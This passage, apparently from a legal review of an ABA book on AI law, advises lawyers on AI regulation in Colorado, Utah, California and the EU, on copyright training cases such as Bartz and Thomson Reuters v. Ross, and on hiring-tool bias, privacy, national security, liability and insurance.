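| Colorado AI Act | Due to take effect in February 2026 | Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it. The new act applies from January 1, 2027 |
| Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | Requires some disclosure of generative AI and stops companies from blaming AI for consumer law violations | Lawmakers narrowed the disclosure duty in 2025 and extended the act to July 2027 |
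| California SB 1047 | A pending bill on the most powerful AI models | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A successor, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | Passed, with duties for high-risk systems and labels for deepfakes | In force since August 2024. Bans on some uses began in February 2025 and duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. High-risk duties were first due in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so lawyers should confirm the date in the EU's Official Journal |
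| Federal action against state AI laws | Not discussed | The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 an executive order told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over AI laws |

The Colorado entry matters most to the landlord because the new act covers leasing. The Chinese-language news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) summarizes the act's duties. A company must notify people before it uses automated technology in an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also tell them how to request more information or a meaningful human review, and they can have wrong personal data corrected. The vendor must describe the tool's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. A lawyer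 should check these details against the Colorado statute, because the report mistakenly describes New York's RAISE Act as a chatbot law, when it concerns the most powerful AI models.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. Until 2030, companies generally have 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated. In a discrimination case under other state law, the vendor and the landlord would share liability according to fault, but the vendor would be liable only if the landlord used the tool as intended.

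The act applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, and the meaning of that phrase was still in dispute this autumn. If a leasing agent glances at the score but decides mainly on references, whether the act applies may depend on the attorney general's rules. His office asked for comments on both a low and a high threshold. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft went beyond the statute in several places. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

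Crenshaw also wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general's office kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw correctly objected that this promise does not bind the office later, so a lawyer can mention the promise to the client but should not plan around it.

Litigation has added to the confusion. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier Colorado act in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes enforcement as suspended. But Colorado has since replaced that act, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the deadline for the new one. The December 2025 executive order does not change that date either, because a president cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding the statute would take an act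 of Congress or a court ruling, so the landlord should prepare for January.

A lawyer also has to look for laws passed after 2024. Connecticut's CART Act began imposing duties in October 2026, according to Mills. Illinois now requires yearly audits by independent third parties under another act, according to 葉.

### Whether principles outlast statutes

The Task Force wrote that the five principles will be best practices "regardless of whether the law requires it". The practical argument for a client is that a company that follows them now will have less to adjust when the law changes.

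Colorado's experience supports this. Suppose the landlord had responded to the 2024 act by setting up notices to applicants, plain explanations and review by a person. The deadline moved and the act was then replaced, but the new act calls for all three, so most of the work would still be useful. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revised law as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes, and people will want an explanation of a bad outcome whatever software produced it. Colorado is a favourable test, though, because the state was rewriting its own law and kept much of the earlier approach.

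The 2023 federal executive order on AI included equity and civil rights among its goals. It lasted less than 15 months, and the next administration wanted references to diversity removed from the NIST framework. Fairness has therefore been a less lasting goal of federal policy than safety or security. Anti-discrimination statutes still bind the landlord, so it should keep testing its tool for bias, but it cannot assume that every regulator will reward it for doing so.

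Principles also offer little guidance when they conflict. To find out whether the score treats racial groups equally, the landlord needs to know or estimate applicants' race, but under the privacy principle it should not collect that information. A full explanation of the score helps honest applicants but may show others how to cheat it and may reveal the vendor's trade secrets. Resolution 604 calls for both transparency and protection of intellectual property, without ranking them. The Task Force acknowledged that codes prioritize different qualities. A statute can settle such questions, as Colorado's does by entitling a rejected applicant to an explanation within 30 days.

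Europe's experience also counts against relying on principles alone. *The European Union's AI Act*, a 2025 book chapter, describes how the EU moved from non-binding ethics codes and industry self-regulation to binding law. It also questions whether the act will turn its "noble aspirations" into real protection. Wing, Draper and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that neither legislation nor standards can govern AI effectively alone. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, want rules that develop with the technology instead of rigid, one-time provisions. Such rules may be good policy, but they give a company more changes to follow.

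A client should use principles to guide whatever would be hard to add later. Records of each decision, a way for staff to overrule the score and access to the vendor's documentation belong in the original design and contract. The wording of notices and the response deadlines can wait for the final rules, since they are easy to change. Where two principles conflict, a named manager should make the choice and write down the reasons. That record would be useful evidence that the company had taken reasonable measures, though it would not guarantee a defence.

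### European practice and the long-term future

Little is known about the book's part on Europe. The publisher's description at Schweitzer Online says it covers AI and the law from the perspective of European practitioners, while Cwik told Law360 that it concerns "using AI" from that perspective. It could be about the AI Act, daily work in European law firms, or both. In any case, a lawyer with a European client needs a current guide that covers more than the AI Act. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Comparisons* (2026) explains that the act applies on top of EU rules on contracts, product liability, data protection, employment and consumer protection. The guide also raises the newer problem of whether a company has consented to a contract that its AI agent negotiated or concluded.

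The same two descriptions each cover the part on the long-term future of AI in one line. Neither mentions loss of human control over AI or catastrophic risk, and there appears to be no public account of whether the book discusses either.

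## Advising on intellectual property, employment, privacy and security

Clients more often ask about a particular problem than about governance in general. For example, a publisher may ask whether an AI company may copy its archive, or an employer may ask whether its hiring software could get it sued. Newman, Aft and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence Cases and Legislation 2025*, found that courts and legislatures in 2024 concentrated on copyright, privacy, bias, civil rights, transparency and consent. The book covers many of these topics, but it was finished before the courts had ruled on the main questions.

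### Training on copyrighted work

Christopher Suarez co-wrote the chapter "Artificial Intelligence and the Intellectual Property Explosion". Steptoe does not name his co-author or outline the argument, and there appears to be no other public account of the chapter. In an endorsement reprinted by Schweitzer Online, David Kappos singles out intellectual property as a strength of the book but does not mention any of the chapter's conclusions.

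In mid-2024 the main question was whether copying works to train a model infringes copyright. The ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence saw a significant risk of infringement and listed pending suits by Getty Images, The New York Times and groups of artists. It wrote that Getty had "proved" infringement by showing AI images that carried its watermark, although the case was still pending. Such suits combine a claim about copying during training with a claim about output that too closely resembles the original, and a developer can win on one and lose on the other.

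The usual defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use. He also allowed the company to scan print books it had bought, but not to keep pirated copies in a permanent library. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,100 for each of some 482,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because the settlement was for piracy and the judge had already found the training itself lawful.

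Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, though with much less enthusiasm. He thought a flood of AI-written books could harm the market for human-written ones, and that such harm would often defeat fair use, but the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on their own facts. In May 2025, the Copyright Office had similarly concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

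The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, was the first appeals court to rule. On September 29, 2026, it upheld Thomson Reuters' win over the startup Ross Intelligence (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Ross's tool took a lawyer's question and returned relevant passages from court opinions (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Ross had trained it on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Westlaw's editors write. The court found 2,243 headnotes original enough for copyright and rejected fair use for a system meant to compete with Westlaw, according to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

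Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. The court stressed that *Ross* was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Mills nonetheless reads the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. A client should not rely on a reading that broad. Madigan (2026) writes for a group that represents copyright owners, but the worry in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, is reasonable. Ross's tool gave its users court opinions, which nobody owns, and Ross still lost. A generative AI company therefore can't assume that non-infringing output will excuse the copying done to train its model.

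The purpose of the model also matters, because a model that writes thrillers competes with the thrillers in its training data, while one that sorts hospital records does not. Licence fees are a harder issue. Both California judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as market harm, and the judge in *Kadrey* called the argument circular, since the fees are due only if training needs permission. An appeals court in a generative AI case will probably have to decide whether the judges were right. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the law as unsettled on November 5.

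A client that trains models should record where it got each work and on what terms, because the outcome in *Bartz* depended on that. It should also respect paywalls and other technical barriers. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 for circumventing such protections. Fair use may not be a defense to that claim, because the statute bans circumvention separately from copying. A client that only uses AI faces more risk from the output. If its AI-generated logo closely copies an artist's drawing, the client can be liable even if it never saw the drawing.

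### Owning what AI produces

The Task Force reported the Copyright Office's view that copyright does not protect works generated by AI rather than by humans. A federal appeals court agreed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where a computer scientist had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

Few clients are in that position, because a person usually contributes something. In January 2025 the Copyright Office explained that people keep copyright in their own text, edits and creative arrangement of AI material, but that prompts alone generally do not make them authors. Suppose a company generates a mascot from a prompt, and an employee then redraws the face and writes a backstory. The company can claim copyright in the new face and the story, but copyright would not stop a rival from copying the rest. Trademark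 law might stop the rival if customers associate the mascot with the company.

Patent law also requires a human inventor. In November 2025 the Patent Office withdrew its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions and told examiners to treat AI as a tool, so the question is whether a person conceived the invention. For both copyright and patents, the client needs dated drafts and notes that show what its people did.

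The terms of service can also undermine a client's rights. The Task Force pointed out that people who used ChatGPT in 2024 gave OpenAI a broad licence to their inputs and outputs. They could opt out of training, but the rest of the licence still applied. OpenAI owed them no duty of confidentiality, so an engineer who pasted in a secret formula could have ended the employer's trade secret protection for it. Terms change often and differ between consumer and business versions, so a lawyer should read the current ones.

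### Connected devices

Suarez is the sole author of "Legal Issues at the Convergence of AI and the Internet of Things". No public source describes its argument. Biographies at the bookseller Fishpond link all three editors to the ABA's earlier book on the Internet of Things, but that is a separate work and doesn't show what Suarez wrote about AI in 2024.

A thermostat that learns when a family is at home creates a security problem as well as a privacy one, because its data would be useful to a burglar. If the software wrongly registers the house as empty and turns off the heat in January, the pipes may burst. The maker can also change the software years after the sale, so the defect may not have existed when the buyer installed the device. A client that sells such products should settle in its supply contracts who issues updates, for how long, and who pays if an update causes damage.

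### Hiring tools and bias

There appears to be no public record of who wrote the book's part on employment law or what they advise. Soon after the book came out, Seyfarth Shaw's *The State of AI Legislation* (2024) reported that Congress had passed no new law specifically on AI in employment decisions.

General discrimination law already applied to employers' AI tools when the book came out, and it still does. AGG's *Bias, Bots, and Boundaries* lists the main statutes as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other traits, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Hinckley Allen's *Use of AI in Employment in an Evolving Legal Landscape* explains that an employer can be liable for a biased tool without intending to discriminate. Employers can also be liable for tools they buy from vendors. Epstein Becker & Green (2024) warned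 that an employer may violate disability law even when a third party runs the software as its agent.

As an illustration, suppose a screening tool passes 48 of 80 applicants from Group A and 12 of 40 from Group B.

| | Applicants | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Group B | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is half of Group A's (30 ÷ 60 = 0.5), so the tool fails. To satisfy the rule, Group B would need a pass rate of at least 48%, which means 20 passes instead of 12.

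The rule ignores sample size, so a lawyer should also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The tool passed half of all applicants, and at that rate about 20 people from Group B would have passed. Eight fewer did, a shortfall of about three standard deviations, which chance would produce roughly twice in 1,000 trials. With a quarter as many applicants (12 of 20 against 3 of 10), the ratio would be the same, but the gap would be only about one and a half standard deviations, which chance could plausibly explain.

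The result is good evidence for a disparate impact claim, which challenges a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others. It does not prove that anyone meant to discriminate, or even that the tool is unlawful. Under Title VII, the employer can defend the tool by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can still win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A passing score would not make the tool legally safe either, because the tool could treat these two groups equally and still reject older applicants or misjudge an applicant with a speech disability.

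Federal enforcement has weakened since the book appeared. Cooley's *How Employers Should Reshape AI Use as Laws Evolve* (2025) describes a "federal reset" in early 2025, with states and courts stepping in. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. But Title VII remains in force, so rejected applicants can still sue.

State and local rules have grown. Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* groups New York, Illinois and Colorado together as places that require disclosure and regular audits, but their laws differ:

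- New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of covered hiring tools, as well as notice to candidates.
- Illinois has, since January 2026, barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and required them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions.
- California has, since October 2025, applied its employment discrimination rules expressly to automated systems and required employers to keep the related records for four years.
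- Colorado's replacement act adds notices and explanations from January 2027.

The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a California federal court. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software without success and sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates, but they mean that vendors, as well as their customers, may face lawsuits.

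AGG and Metz Lewis both tell employers to keep an inventory of every AI tool that affects hiring. AGG also recommends keeping a human in the loop, but how much that helps depends on which applications the person reads. In the illustration, a recruiter who reads only the 60 applications that passed will never review the 60 rejections, which are the decisions most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

### Privacy and cybersecurity

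No public source appears to identify who wrote the book's parts on cybersecurity, privacy and national security or to describe the advice in them, so the Task Force's Year 1 Report is the nearest substitute.

The book listed several privacy problems with the data that companies collect from websites on a massive scale. One is repurposing, such as using photographs that people posted for their friends to train a face-recognition system. Another is spillover, where the data also reveals something about people who weren't the target, such as friends in the background of a photograph. A company can also build a digital dossier on someone and use it to tailor anything from advertising to messages meant to sway that person's vote. The Task Force said that in some cases no law restricted these practices, and that some existing laws were too weak to deter them.

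California has since filled part of the gap. Its privacy regulator's new rules require some businesses to assess the risks of their data processing, and from January 2027 they give people rights over automated technology used in significant decisions about them. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. It does not cover voice imitation, which Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, raised in the Year 1 Report when he discussed Scarlett Johansson's complaint that OpenAI had adopted a voice just like hers. A client who wants to use a synthetic voice still has to check state law on publicity rights, and should get written consent from anyone it imitates.

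On cybersecurity, the Task Force expected AI to strengthen both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use it to write convincing fraudulent messages, and defenders can use it to flag unusual behaviour on a network. Some good defences work even when nobody can detect the fake. If a finance clerk gets a video call from the "chief executive" asking for $200,000, calling back on a known number will expose even a perfect imitation. Baker McKenzie's *The ABA Cybersecurity Handbook* announces a fourth edition of the ABA's guide that covers the emerging risks of AI. That edition is a better place to start than part of a general book from 2024.

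### National security

National security law can apply to clients that do no defence work. *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025) cites federal statutes on emergency economic powers, foreign investment and export controls. A startup that takes money from a foreign investor may need government review of the deal, and one that sends advanced chips or technical data abroad may need an export licence.

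These rules can change faster than a book can be updated. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule. A lawyer should check the current regulations before each deal.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

None of the book's known chapters deals with liability, so the guidance here comes from the Year 1 Report and the courts. Someone injured by an AI system might sue its developer, the deployer that offered it to the public, or the user who acted on its output.

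Much of a developer's liability depends on whether software counts as a product. If it does, the developer may owe damages for a defect even if the developer was careful, while a claim over a service usually requires proof of carelessness. The Task Force noted in 2024 that courts had not settled this question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce an appeals ruling.

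In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision does not bind US courts, but they are unlikely to find the argument more convincing.

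Courts can also divide the blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned one-third of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla, whose Autopilot system was on, and two-thirds to the driver. Tesla was still held liable for about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and contested the verdict.

Insurance may cover some of these losses. The Task Force distinguished harm to others from losses that the business itself suffers, and suggested a type of policy for each risk:

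| Risk | Suggested cover |
|---|---|
| Wrongful collection or leaks of data | Cyber insurance that expressly covers AI. Employment practices insurance may also respond if the data concerns staff or applicants |
| Fraud using AI | Crime or fraud insurance |
| AI output that infringes copyright | Technology errors and omissions insurance |
| Patent claims | Possibly a specialty policy for defence costs |
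| A faulty AI system | Product liability insurance for the provider |
| A model that performs worse than promised | A performance guarantee, such as Munich Re's aiSure |

In its copyright entry, the Task Force described the risk as lawsuits over training data but recommended an insurance policy that covers infringing output. A developer facing a claim like *Bartz* would need to check that its policy also covers training. General liability policies may also cover less than they did in 2024, because since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI. A lawyer should look for such exclusions at every renewal.

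An indemnity clause, in which a vendor promises to pay for specified losses, protects the customer only within its limits. If the hiring tool's vendor caps its indemnity at one year's fee of $50,000, and the employer settles a discrimination suit for $1 million, the employer must pay the remaining $950,000.
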